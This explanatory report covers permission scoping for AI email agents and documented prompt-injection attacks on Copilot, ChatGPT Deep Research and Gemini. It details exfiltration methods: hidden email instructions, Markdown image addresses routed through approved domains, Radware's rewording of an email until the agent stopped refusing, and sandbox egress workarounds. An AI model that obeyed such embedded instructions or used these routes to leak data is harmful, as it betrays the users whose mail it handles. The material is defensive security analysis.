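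Part of the trouble was that the models saw only the permissions' names. In a separate test, where every option was minimal, they picked the grant with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time when they saw only the names and 79.9% of the time when they also saw how many operations each grant included. Yang and colleagues' tool-choice tests could not reveal this weakness because their reviewers discarded scenarios in which the difference in privilege was unclear. Xu's test was easier than real work in one respect, because the models chose permissions from a list instead of writing the request themselves.

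### MiniScope: computing the scopes for a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sits between the agent and the user's services and automatically chooses the smallest permission a task needs. Before it handles any requests, the program uses each service's public documentation to find which methods each scope allows. If one scope's methods are a subset of another's, it places the first scope below the second in a hierarchy.

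When the user asks for something, the agent submits a plan of the tool calls it intends to make. MiniScope gives each scope *v* a variable *x_v*, which is 1 if the grant includes the scope and 0 if it doesn't, and finds the values that minimise

*Σ cost(v) · x_v,*

on condition that at least one chosen scope allows each planned call. The cost of a scope depends on how many methods it allows. If the result includes scopes the agent does not yet hold, the user can allow them permanently, for the session or once, or refuse. The agent then receives a session token, while MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials. It intercepts every call and forwards it with those credentials only if the approved scopes cover it.

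The cost formula determines a choice that Xu would leave to a person. On the BigQuery figures, a cost based on the number of methods favours the scope with 144 methods that change data. It can also lead the solver to allow more methods than necessary. Suppose two narrow scopes allow 8 and 7 methods, with 5 in common, so that together they allow 10. A broader scope allows the same 10 and 2 more. The narrow scopes have a total cost of 15 and the broad one has a cost of 12, so the solver picks the broad one. Developers can replace the formula, and they should at least count each overlapping method only once.

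Zhu and colleagues show how MiniScope deals with a hostile email. A user asks the agent to reply to a message about an event, and MiniScope gets approval to read the mailbox. The message tells the agent to delete it after replying, so the agent adds a deletion to its plan. MiniScope then asks the user for permission to send and delete. The user refuses, and the task stops before the agent sends the reply or deletes the message. The user was expecting a request to send, and might well have approved this one without noticing that it also covered deletion.

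### What a scope leaves out

Once the user has allowed the agent to send mail, MiniScope cannot stop a hostile message from changing the recipient, because a scope usually permits an operation with any values. A scope can allow replies without specifying the thread, or payments without fixing the amount. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the operator, such as "transfer", from its operands, such as $100 and Bob. A user who wants the agent to send Bob $100 has to let it make transfers in general.

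Counting the API methods each scope allows can make the wrong scope look smaller. In Google Calendar, `events.public.readonly` covers only public events but allows more methods than `events.readonly`, so MiniScope places it higher in the hierarchy. For an agent that only needs to read public events, a choice based on method counts would favour `events.readonly`, which also exposes private events.

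Vendors cannot fix this just by writing more scopes. A bank could offer a scope for transfers up to $500, but it would need others for each recipient and for each combination of recipient and amount. Some values also don't exist yet when the user gives permission. If the task is to pay a quarter of a credit card balance, the amount depends on what the card company reports later. Rich Authorization Requests can carry exact values, but according to Sharma and colleagues, each call would then need its own permission, which is close to asking the user to confirm every step.

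The software that runs the agent could check the values instead, but often doesn't by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of several common agent frameworks, found that they controlled which tools an agent could use but did not authorise each call.

### Progent: rules for the values in a call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) adds a check between an agent and its tools. A Progent policy is a list of rules, and each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the call's arguments meet a condition. A rule might allow Slack messages only if the recipient is Alice. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers.

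A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads any outside content. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user, Alice, asks the agent to do the tasks in an email with the subject "TODOs for the week". The first policy allows only a search for that email. The task in the email is to summarise recent messages and post the summary to Alice's Slack account, so the model proposes a second policy that also allows the agent to read mail, look up Slack details and post to Slack. After the agent looks up Alice's Slack name, a third policy limits posts to that name. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to `eve@evil.com`. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call and the agent goes on to post the summary.

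The model that proposes these changes also reads the hostile message, so an attacker might get it to add a rule for sending email. Progent therefore passes every proposal to an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether a logical statement holds for all possible values. The solver checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one didn't. A change that allows no new calls takes effect at once. Any other change needs a person's approval, unless the user has set Progent to accept or reject all such changes automatically.

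In the example, the second policy needed approval because it added three tools, and a rule for sending mail to Eve would need approval too. Both requests come from text in an email, and the solver can't distinguish which one serves the user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises this objection, warning that hostile tool results may lead Progent's updates to relax its limits. The solver prevents an update from relaxing them without approval, but the approver still has to recognise a bad request. Progent checks only tool calls, so it doesn't stop false or harmful text in the agent's answer.

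### PAuth: deriving the values from the task

PAuth, a system by Sharma and colleagues, moves the check to the services and treats the user's request as the permission. In their main example, the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of the balance on a Citi credit card from a Chase bank account if that balance is over $1,000.

The user signs this text so that the agent cannot alter it, and the agent sends it to both companies. At Chase, a language model translates the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The model sees the request and the tool descriptions but no outside data, so an attacker has no way to insert an instruction. Ordinary code then extracts the part of the program that determines the transfer, which Sharma and colleagues call a slice. Here the slice allows one payment from the user's account to the Citi card, for a quarter of the Citi balance, provided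 the balance is above $1,000.

Chase needs to know the Citi balance but cannot trust the agent to report it. When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns it in a signed envelope, a record that ties the figure to the request that produced it. If the balance is $1,200, the agent attaches the envelope to a request to transfer $300. Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that the balance is more than $1,000, and checks that the transfer is a quarter of it. If a hostile web page has led the agent to ask for $301, or to pay someone called John, the request doesn't match and Chase asks the user whether to allow it.

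This works well when the task determines every value, but it cannot predict text that a model composes. PAuth represents such text with a placeholder that matches nothing, so any call that depends on it goes to the user. An agent that writes replies would need the user's approval before sending each one. PAuth also relies on the user to read every task carefully before signing it, and on the services to have language models that translate the task correctly. Every service involved also receives the whole request.

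### What the three methods stop and what they cost

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two existing benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates banking, Slack, travel and office work with hostile instructions hidden in the data, and ASB covers ten more kinds of agent. Sharma and colleagues built their own, AuthBench, by adapting AgentDojo's tasks and adding online shopping. Zhu and colleagues used a language model to help write requests for ten real applications, and measured how small the granted permissions were, how much delay MiniScope added and how often users had to respond.

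| Method | Attacks stopped | Legitimate work lost | Burden on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | Not measured | Not measured | Confirmation rate of 18–60% in a simulation of three months' Gmail use |
| Progent | On AgentDojo, 1.0% of attacks succeeded (39.9% without Progent); on ASB, 3.9% (70.3% without it) | Little or none, according to Shi and colleagues | 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval |
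| PAuth | All 634 unauthorised calls held for the user's decision | None of 100 fully specified tasks interrupted; 29 of 100 interrupted in their original wording | Careful reading of each task, plus a dialog for every call that doesn't match |

MiniScope's results support using a solver to choose permissions, though they provide little evidence about attacks. When Zhu and colleagues had language models choose the permissions instead, proprietary models found the smallest set in 70–83% of cases and open-source models in 20–34%. The solver was also much cheaper to run, and MiniScope as a whole increased an agent's running time by at most 7%.

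Progent's figures come from an unfavourable setting in which it accepted every request to expand a policy, as a careless user might. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model writes before it can read anything hostile. That policy alone cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. With a human reviewer the rate fell to zero, but Shi and colleagues assumed a security-conscious person who would reject a malicious address, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary users. The main tests also used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded only 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it, so Progent may have fewer attacks to stop with newer models.

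PAuth's perfect score shows that the system noticed all 634 bad calls, not that a user would have refused them, because Sharma and colleagues count a call as blocked when it triggers a dialog. They made the bad calls by changing amounts and recipients, using tools the task didn't need, or skipping conditions, and didn't test an attacker who adapted to the system. They also rewrote vague tasks for the main test. For example, a request to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels" became one that gave her name, address and two channels. In practice, the user or the agent would have to supply those details. The translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, depending on the model, and each service has to pay for its own.

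AuthBench, a benchmark by Yan and colleagues, tests whether coding agents can predict which permissions a task needs. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that even leading models tested on AuthBench left out access they needed and included access they didn't. A grant with both errors can block useful work while exposing other data.

### The pressure to grant more

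The main objection to tight permissions is that they disrupt useful work, and people respond by granting too much access. Oso's *Least Privilege Manifesto* describes an employee who needed one thing in a sales program, was made an administrator because nobody wanted to find the right permission, and is still an administrator five years later. Oso's chief executive, Graham Neray, argues that outside coding, most companies now deploy agents that are too restricted to do anything useful. Oso sells permissions software, and its figure that users never touch 96% of their permissions comes from its own data. The figure is evidence that excess permissions build up, but not that narrower ones would have interrupted anyone's work.

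Research on agents has independently found excessive permissions. Zhu and colleagues found six connectors in real use that requested more access than they needed, and observe that people who build their own agents often grant full access because configuring each application is complicated. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills and judged 6,590 (just under 10%) over-privileged. Skills are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. The count comes from an automated detector that is accurate but makes some errors.

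There is also evidence that limits can reduce the useful work agents complete. Agents fulfilled fewer requests behind Millstone and colleagues' proxy than without it. On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a filter that removed whole tools from the agent before it started. With the filter, the agent completed fewer legitimate tasks and more attacks got through than with Progent's finer rules, because the filter could only remove a tool altogether or allow it with any values. *SkillScope* likewise reports that its restrictions prevented 88.56% of the excessive actions while legitimate tasks still finished. The loss therefore seems to depend heavily on how well the limit fits the task, although the developers of each system ran these tests themselves.

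People notice a missing permission much sooner than an unnecessary one. A summariser that can't open attachments fails the first time someone needs one, and the user complains. One that can delete messages causes no trouble until an attack or a mistake, so a developer who responds only to complaints will keep adding permissions. Tests can also miss excess access because, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out, a normal run may never use it. The paper proposes that benchmarks record wrongly rejected plans and interruptions to the user as well as violations. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) defines a similar measure, the over-block rate: the share of tasks needing authorisation that fail because the agent never received a tool it could legitimately have used.

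Permissions also outlast the tasks that justified them. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes whether each call is authorised from whether a grant stays minimal over its lifetime. MiniScope can meet the first condition but not the second, because if a user chooses "Always allow" for a scope, its solver treats that scope as already granted in every later session, including those that don't need it. Oso's remedy is to compare permissions with the access log and remove unused ones. This works for routine jobs, but it would also remove a permission that an agent needs once a year.

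For an agent with a fixed role, most of the work of choosing permissions comes at the start. A developer can run the summariser on a sample of ordinary mail with the smallest plausible grant, see which calls the service rejects, and add only the scopes the job needs. A general assistant gets a new kind of task every day, so it needs either a broad standing grant or a system such as Progent that sets new limits for each task.

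## Summarising with read-only access

A mail summariser usually needs only one scope, which lets it read the mailbox but not send, delete or alter anything. However, the scope rarely limits how much of the mailbox the agent reads, and it doesn't control what happens to the summary after the model writes it. In 2025, researchers showed that an outsider could use these two gaps to steal company data through an assistant that couldn't send mail.

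### From the request to the screen

When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, to summarise her recent mail, software in Copilot first searches for material that fits the request. It inserts the retrieved text into the language model's prompt, and the model bases its answer on that text. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes this process as retrieval-augmented generation. Copilot can search all the mail and files the employee can open, so a stranger's message may end up in the same prompt as a confidential project plan.

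The model often receives text that the employee would never see. An email can be formatted like a web page, so its sender can hide words with white letters on a white background or a tiny font, and the model still receives them. It also receives far more than the summary will contain. The data-security company Varonis tested Copilot Personal, the consumer version, with a connected Gmail account. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), Copilot could read full message bodies, including one with a password in plain text.

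The model's answer is text that may include Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. The program that displays the answer, such as Outlook, Teams or a web browser, turns the Markdown into formatted text. If the answer includes an image, the program requests it from the web address the model wrote.

The mail service can apply the read-only scope only when the software fetches the messages, because it isn't involved in any other step. It doesn't receive the prompt, the answer or the display's request for an image.

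### What read-only access prevents

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes an attack that a read-only scope would stop. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) imagines an email asking his assistant to forward his password-reset messages to the sender and then delete them from the inbox, which would hide the theft.

Read-only access also makes mistakes easy to correct, because the original messages are still in the mailbox. But this only helps if the user notices the mistake before acting on it. If the summary gives the wrong date for a payment, she may miss the deadline even though the original message has the right date.

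### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them by collecting the private data and sending it through the outbound channel. The attack requires all three. An agent that reads only public web pages has no private data to steal, and one that reads only the user's own notes never receives the attacker's instructions. If the agent has no outbound channel, the attacker may still mislead it but never receives the data.

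A mail summariser has access to private data and is exposed to untrusted content, because the mailbox is private and anyone who knows the address can write to it. The developer therefore has to concentrate on the outbound channel. Willison warns that there are almost limitless ways to send data out, since any web request can carry it, whether the agent calls a service, the display loads an image, or the user clicks a link. When a program requests a page or an image, it sends the server the part of the web address after the server's name. That part can contain a password as easily as a file name, and the attacker can then read it in the server's log.

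Another approach is to detect hostile messages before the model reads them. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". Some arithmetic shows why. If a filter has a 95% chance of catching each message, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *n* messages gets through is

*1 − 0.95ⁿ.*

For 20 messages, this is about 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, so 20 copies of the same message might all fail. But an attacker who rewords the message after each failure may do better than the formula predicts, and sending another email costs almost nothing.

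Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of theft since 2023, and says the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel. But a vendor can only do this for its own product. A user who connects a mail tool from one supplier to a web tool from another may create a combination that neither supplier has checked.

### Data that leaves through the display

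EchoLeak, an attack that stole company data through Copilot, sent the data out through the displayed answer. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found it in January 2025. The attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about an internal matter, its search retrieved the attacker's email along with the company's own material. Copilot's answer then included an image whose address contained confidential information, and the employee's screen requested the image without her clicking anything.

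Copilot could not send email, so an instruction to mail the data to the attacker would have failed. But the attack got past all three of Microsoft's defences against less direct ways of getting the data out.

| Microsoft's defence | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looked for instructions aimed at Copilot | The email read like a business request to its human recipient |
| A filter that removed external links from answers | The filter missed a form of Markdown link that gives the address separately, at the end of the text |
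| A list of approved domains from which the display could load images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch any outside address passed to it |

The email also included an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer didn't show where the instructions came from. At most, the employee would have seen what looked like a broken image.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published its findings in June, and reported no sign that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral still call EchoLeak the first known case of someone weaponising a prompt injection to steal data from an AI system in production. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) describes it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. His description seems fairer, since EchoLeak was also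 a researchers' demonstration, though an unusually thorough one.

A year later, Varonis found a similar route through the search page of Copilot's business version. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack in which the hostile instructions came in a link instead of an email. The link led to a genuine Microsoft page and included a search query, which Copilot treated as a prompt. When the victim clicked, Copilot searched her mailbox and put the title of an email into an image address. Some titles contain login codes, as the stolen one in Varonis' example did.

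Microsoft had tried to prevent this by wrapping Copilot's finished answer in a code block, which makes a browser show image commands as plain text. But the browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it and requested the image before the wrapping was in place. The request went to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which was an approved domain. Bing's image search then fetched the attacker's address from its own servers, where the browser's restrictions didn't apply. Microsoft patched the flaw and rated it critical. However, its score on the standard ten-point severity scale was only 6.5, against 7.5 in the US National Vulnerability Database, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

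SearchLeak didn't need a hostile email, so a filter on incoming mail would not have stopped it. Like EchoLeak, it relied on an approved service that would fetch an outside address. Varonis advises companies to treat every such service as a possible route for data to leave, and to clean a model's answer as the browser displays it instead of afterwards.

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with an email, one of which again put the data in an image address that Bing fetched. The research team, now part of the security company Cato Networks, had also found EchoLeak. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, the team reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026, only weeks after Varonis had published SearchLeak. Microsoft evidently found it hard to close even a known kind of channel completely.

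### Data that leaves through the agent's tools

A display that shows only plain text would have stopped the attacks through images, but not ShadowLeak, in which the agent leaked the data through its own browsing. ShadowLeak targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. A user could connect it to Gmail and let it search the web in the same task. In Radware's *ShadowLeak* demonstration, the user asked for research on that day's mail about a new employee. The agent read a personnel message with the employee's name and address, then a hostile email, and opened a URL that contained the name and address.

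At first, the agent refused direct instructions to send personal data to an outside address, and when it thought an address was suspicious, it searched for it online instead of opening it. Radware's researchers, who could see parts of the model's reasoning, kept revising the email until the request looked like a routine company procedure. They also had the agent encode the data, so that later checks received only a harmless-looking string. After that, the attack worked every time, though Radware doesn't say how many tests it ran.

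The requests came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's company could not see them in its own network traffic. Nothing unusual appeared on the user's screen either. Radware also found that the agent could open any address, while ChatGPT displayed images only from a limited set of sites. Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

Copilot Personal had a similar weakness, which Varonis calls CoSnitch. To summarise a web page, Copilot has to request it, so the feature can also send data out. Varonis built a link that ran a prompt as soon as the victim opened it. The prompt made Copilot look something up in the connected Gmail account, add the result to a web address and summarise the page at that address. Network monitoring could not distinguish this from a request for an ordinary page. Varonis reported the problem in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches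 in August 2026.

The other two ReLeak attacks used tools that don't appear to send data. In one, Copilot created a document with confidential data in a web address, and Microsoft's background software requested the address while processing the file. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that this worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Punto Informatico reports that the data could leave after the conversation had ended. In the other attack, Copilot ran code that sent the data directly to an outside server. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox for such code blocked outgoing traffic, but the researchers found ways around the block. A developer who relies on such a sandbox should test whether code inside it can reach an outside server before trusting the documentation.

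None of these cases has any known victims, but that is only moderately reassuring, because several of the attacks were designed so that a victim would notice almost nothing. OpenAI or Microsoft could look for traces on its own servers, but a customer would have very little evidence to examine. Radware, Varonis and Cato all sell security products and have an interest in alarming findings, but the fixes made by the affected vendors confirm that the flaws were real.

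### A fuller specification for the reader

For a mail summariser, read-only access is a good start, but the developer also has to restrict what the agent can reach, how its answer is displayed, how much mail it receives, whose permissions it uses and what it remembers. Each restriction makes the summariser less useful to the user in some way.

The agent should have only the tool that fetches messages, with no ability to browse the web, run code or create documents. This makes it less useful, since it can't open an article that a newsletter links to or check whether a flight in a booking confirmation is late. The user can do those things herself, or give them to a separate agent without access to her mail. Allowing the mail agent to visit only approved sites is a weaker safeguard, because the EchoLeak and SearchLeak attacks both sent data out through approved services.

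The display should treat the answer as plain text from the first character, without loading images or turning addresses into links. Readers will rarely miss the images, but they will often want a link to the original message. The software around the model fetched the messages, so it can safely put a link to each one beside the summary without using any address the model has written.

The more mail the model can read, the more an attacker can steal. The user in Radware's demonstration asked only about that day's messages, but this limit existed only in her prompt. It is safer for the software to fetch a named folder or a range of dates and pass those messages to the model, without giving the model a search tool. A read-only scope often covers the whole mailbox, so the developer usually has to build this limit into the software that holds the token.

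Limiting the agent to a date range reduces how much other mail it can read alongside a hostile message, though it won't keep hostile mail out, because an attacker can send a message at any time. An agent summarising yesterday's mail each morning doesn't need to read last year's contracts, and most of the login codes it sees will have expired. But it may misunderstand a reply such as "yes, go ahead" if the question arrived last week, and it will miss anything urgent from this morning. The user should be able to widen the range for a single task.

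The narrowest useful range is one message. If the software runs the model separately on each email and lists the results side by side, a hostile email never shares a prompt with data worth stealing. This requires more runs, and the summary can't connect related messages. Having the model merge the results into one paragraph weakens the protection again, because the output from a hostile email could carry instructions into the merged prompt.

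Choosing which folders an agent can read is also safer than trying to exclude sensitive messages. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* reports that Microsoft has acknowledged a bug that let Copilot summarise emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts, despite policies meant to protect them. Microsoft has fixed the bug. It would not have affected an agent that could read only the inbox.

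A company's summariser should work with the rights of the person who asked for the summary, not those of a shared account. But those rights are only an upper limit, and they are often too broad. According to People Matters, which draws on a report by Fortune, old sharing settings, public links and overly large groups let employees open files that nobody meant them to see. Few people find these files by hand. Michael Bargury of Zenity points out that companies relied on this difficulty to deter curious people, but agents "don't get frustrated or tired".

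To fix this, someone has to review the sharing settings, and some employees will lose access they rely on. Bargury compares keeping sensitive data out of an agent's reach to Whac-a-Mole, and wants companies to focus on detecting misuse and reacting quickly. He may be right about a general assistant that can search a whole company's files. But a summariser that receives one folder is much easier to restrict, and monitoring may detect a theft only after the data is gone.

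The agent also should not carry what it reads into later conversations. In the CoSnitch research, Varonis asked Copilot to summarise a web page with hidden instructions, and Copilot saved those instructions to its permanent memory, where they affected every later conversation. Changing the password did not remove them; the user had to find the entry in the memory settings and delete it. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, an account of a conference talk, also covers attacks that persist in Microsoft 365 Copilot's memory. Microsoft has since patched these attacks. An agent with read-only access to the mailbox may still be able to write to its own memory, and one hostile message can then distort summaries for months.

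Without a memory, the agent won't learn that the user always wants to see invoices and never wants to see newsletters. She can instead enter these preferences on a settings page, which the software adds to each prompt and the agent cannot change. This takes a little more effort than correcting the agent in conversation, but it means only she can decide what carries over from one summary to the next.

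### False and manipulated summaries

Even with all these restrictions, an attacker can use the summary to deceive the person who reads it. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, July 2025) describes a demonstration using Gemini, Google's assistant in Gmail. A researcher had submitted it to 0din, Mozilla's programme that rewards people for finding flaws in AI systems. The attacker sent an email containing hidden text. When the recipient clicked "Summarize this email", Gemini added a false security warning that seemed to come from Google.

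In TechBriefly's (2025) example, the warning said that the user's Gmail password was compromised and gave a support phone number that would connect her to the attacker. The email needed no attachment or direct link, so a conventional mail filter had less to detect. Gemini didn't need permission to send or change anything, and no data left the mailbox, because the user herself would give the attacker her password over the phone.

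The attack works because people trust a password warning in Google's own summary panel more than they would trust the same warning in an email from a stranger. Opening the original email gives them no reason to doubt the warning, because the instructions are invisible there.

Google said it had seen no evidence of anyone using this attack on real users and was strengthening its defences. Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) reports that Google had updated its models to recognise such instructions and blocks phishing links. Blocking links helps, but it would not remove a phone number.

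SC Media's *Phishing potentially facilitated by Google Gemini exploitation* mentions two other countermeasures: removing hidden text before the model reads the email, and filtering the summary afterwards. Removing hidden text would have stopped the Gemini demonstration, and the user loses almost nothing because she was never meant to see that text. But an attacker can also write instructions in plain view and make them look like ordinary business, as in the EchoLeak email. A filter on the summary could flag phone numbers and urgent warnings whatever the email looked like. It would also flag genuine messages from the user's bank, and people soon learn to ignore a filter that does this too often.

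Showing the sender's address beside each summary can also help, because a password warning from an unknown sender then looks much less like a message from Google. The application has to add the address itself, since a manipulated model could write a false one. This is simple when the model summarises each message in a separate run, but harder when it combines twenty messages into a paragraph. The application can also reserve a separate place for real security alerts and tell users that the summary panel never contains them.

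Manipulation can also hide a danger. Varonis showed that an instruction in Copilot's memory could make Copilot describe a known software vulnerability as harmless. An administrator who relied on that answer might leave the software unpatched. A false reassurance is harder to notice than a false alarm because it gives the reader no reason to investigate.

Models also leave things out or get them wrong without an attacker, and a fluent summary doesn't show what is missing. The software can list every message it fetched, with its sender and subject, so the user can check whether the summary skipped one. The list takes time to read, and it won't reveal whether the summary gets a date or amount wrong.

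The user can catch these errors only by opening the original, which uses up some of the time the summary saved. This is seldom worth doing for newsletters. But if a summary says a supplier has changed its bank details, she should open the message before paying and call the supplier on a number she already has, since the email itself may be the fraud.

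## Drafting without the right to send

A drafting agent reads a conversation, writes a reply and saves it in the Drafts folder, where the user can correct, delete or send it. Saving the draft is the only operation this adds to summarising, but neither Gmail nor Outlook offers a permission for that alone. In Gmail, every scope that lets a program save drafts also lets it send mail. Outlook has a separate permission for sending, but its permission for saving drafts also lets the program delete the user's other messages.

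### Why sending is the boundary

A user can correct a wrong delivery date in a draft in a few seconds, but if the agent sends the reply, the customer may plan around that date before anyone notices. Nylas, which sells software for connecting programs to mailboxes, says the same applies to attacks, because the user can delete a hostile draft with one click but nobody can recall a message that has reached someone's inbox.

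A sent message can also commit the person whose name is on it. Suppose a supplier asks whether a price rise is acceptable and the agent answers "yes, that's fine". The supplier can't tell that a program wrote this, and will probably start charging the new price.

Sending is also the easiest way for an attacker to get data out. A drafter already reads private mail and strangers' messages, so adding a send function completes Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. The EchoLeak attack hid the stolen data in an image address because Copilot couldn't send email. If an agent can send, the attacker only needs to persuade it to forward a message.

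OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes a similar distinction in ChatGPT. Under the "Important actions" setting, ChatGPT asks the user before taking an action that might affect the world beyond the chat, reveal private data or be hard to reverse. Sending an email to a customer can meet all three conditions, while saving a draft in the user's own mailbox normally meets none.

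Nylas also claims that reads are reversible, which is true only if the agent has no way to pass on what it has read. A drafting agent therefore needs the same restrictions on browsing, display and memory as a summarising agent, as well as a limit on sending.

### Gmail's scopes

Google publishes the full list of Gmail scopes. These are the ones that matter most for a drafter:

| Scope | What it allows | Can the agent save a draft? | Can it send? |
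|---|---|---|---|
| `gmail.readonly` | View messages and settings | No | No |
| `gmail.send` | Send mail | No | Yes |
| `gmail.compose` | Manage drafts and send mail | Yes | Yes |
| `gmail.modify` | Read, compose and send mail | Yes | Yes |
| `mail.google.com` | All of these, plus permanent deletion | Yes | Yes |

In Gmail, a developer can get permission to send without permission to draft, but can't get permission to draft without permission to send. Another scope, for Gmail add-ons, works only while the user is interacting with the add-on, but it too covers both drafts and sending.

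The `gmail.compose` scope permits sending as well as drafting, though its name is easy to misread. Verdent's *Gmail MCP Server*, a software vendor's setup guide, recommends the scope "for draft creation without sending", a few lines after describing it as permission to create and send drafts. A developer who followed this advice would wrongly believe that Gmail was blocking the agent from sending.

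The developer can avoid the problem by giving the agent only `gmail.readonly`. The agent then shows the proposed reply in its own window, and the user copies it into Gmail. ChatGPT users had to do this until June 2026, when OpenAI added a way to send from the chat, according to Digital Trends' *You can now send emails directly from ChatGPT on the web*. Copying is a nuisance for someone who answers fifty messages a day, but Gmail itself enforces the read-only limit. The agent also cannot add another recipient, because the user addresses each message herself.

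### Outlook's permissions

Programs access Outlook mail through Microsoft Graph, which requires the `Mail.ReadWrite` permission to create a draft and `Mail.Send` to send a message. A related permission, `Mail.ReadWrite.Shared`, also covers shared mailboxes. It allows a program to create, read, update and delete mail but does "not include permission to send mail", according to the Graph Permissions Explorer, a third-party copy of Microsoft's descriptions.

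A developer can therefore give a drafter `Mail.ReadWrite` and leave out `Mail.Send`. Graph will then reject any request to send, even if the developer has left a send tool on the agent's list by mistake.

A drafter has no reason to delete mail, but `Mail.ReadWrite` lets it. In *Mail.Write permission granularity*, a developer posting as poiuytrez (2021) asked Microsoft for a narrower permission that would cover only creating messages. The request is still marked "New" and has no comments. Until Microsoft adds a narrower permission, `Mail.ReadWrite` may be the smallest one that allows drafting, even though it grants much more access than drafting requires.

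When a program runs under its own identity instead of a signed-in user's, `Mail.ReadWrite` also lets it update items in any mailbox in the company, unless an administrator limits it to particular ones. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Limits App Access to Sensitive Message Properties* (2026) recommends setting this limit with role-based access control for applications, a feature of Microsoft's mail server. For a personal drafting agent, using the signed-in user's rights is simpler.

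Connecting through another company's software can change which permissions a program needs. In *Why is Mail.ReadWrite required for sending emails via Microsoft Graph API?*, Dishant reports that sending through Nylas worked only after he added `Mail.ReadWrite`. He suspected that Nylas was saving each message as a draft before sending it. A company that separates the drafting and sending permissions in Graph should check that its supplier's software doesn't require both.

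### Changing messages that have already arrived

`Mail.ReadWrite` has also let programs rewrite messages that the user has received. An agent could change the account number in a supplier's email, and a user who checked a summary against the original would find the same false number in both.

From 31 December 2026, Microsoft plans to require programs to have a further permission, such as `Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite`, to change the subject, body, recipients and certain other properties of any message that isn't a draft (*Breaking Change Ahead*, 2026). An administrator must approve this permission. Programs can still mark messages as read or flag them without it. Microsoft announced the date in March and doesn't seem to have postponed it.

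A drafting agent should not need the new permission, because `Mail.ReadWrite` will still be enough for drafts. In a reply under Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026), product manager Thomas Mechelke advises developers to keep using the older permission wherever it suffices. The new permission includes everything the old one allows, so requesting it as a precaution gives the agent access it does not need.

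Even without the right to send, an agent with `Mail.ReadWrite` can still delete received mail and alter any draft, including one the user wrote herself or has just finished checking. A careful design stops the agent from editing a draft after the user has approved it, because her approval should apply only to the exact message she saw.

### Withholding the send function

A developer can build a draft-only Gmail agent by putting another program between the agent and Gmail. That program holds the token and gives the agent a function for creating drafts but none for sending them.

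To draft a reply, the agent gives the intermediary the text and the identifier of the original message. The intermediary uses the token to save the draft in Gmail, then returns the draft's identifier to the agent, which never receives the token. If instructions in a hostile email lead the agent to request "send", the request fails because the intermediary has no such function. The user later opens the draft in Gmail and sends it with her own login.

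Nylas also recommends that its customers give agents functions for reading and drafting email but not for sending it. It says that 80% of useful work by email agents needs no permission to send, but gives no data for the figure. Glama's *gmail-mcp-server* listing describes a server whose only function is to save a plain-text draft for the owner to review and send.

The intermediary's token can still send mail, so Gmail won't block a message that the intermediary sends by mistake. The intermediary's code must accept only the operations the developer intended. If it forwards whatever request the agent writes, the agent can send mail even without a tool called "send". The token must also be stored where the agent can't read it. An agent that can run shell commands on the same computer might find the token in a configuration file and use it to contact Gmail directly.

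The user also has to trust the company that runs the intermediary. It can read the mail her token covers and could send messages in her name, and an intruder who broke into its servers could do the same. The company can also add a send function later without asking her to approve a new scope, because the one she approved already covers sending.

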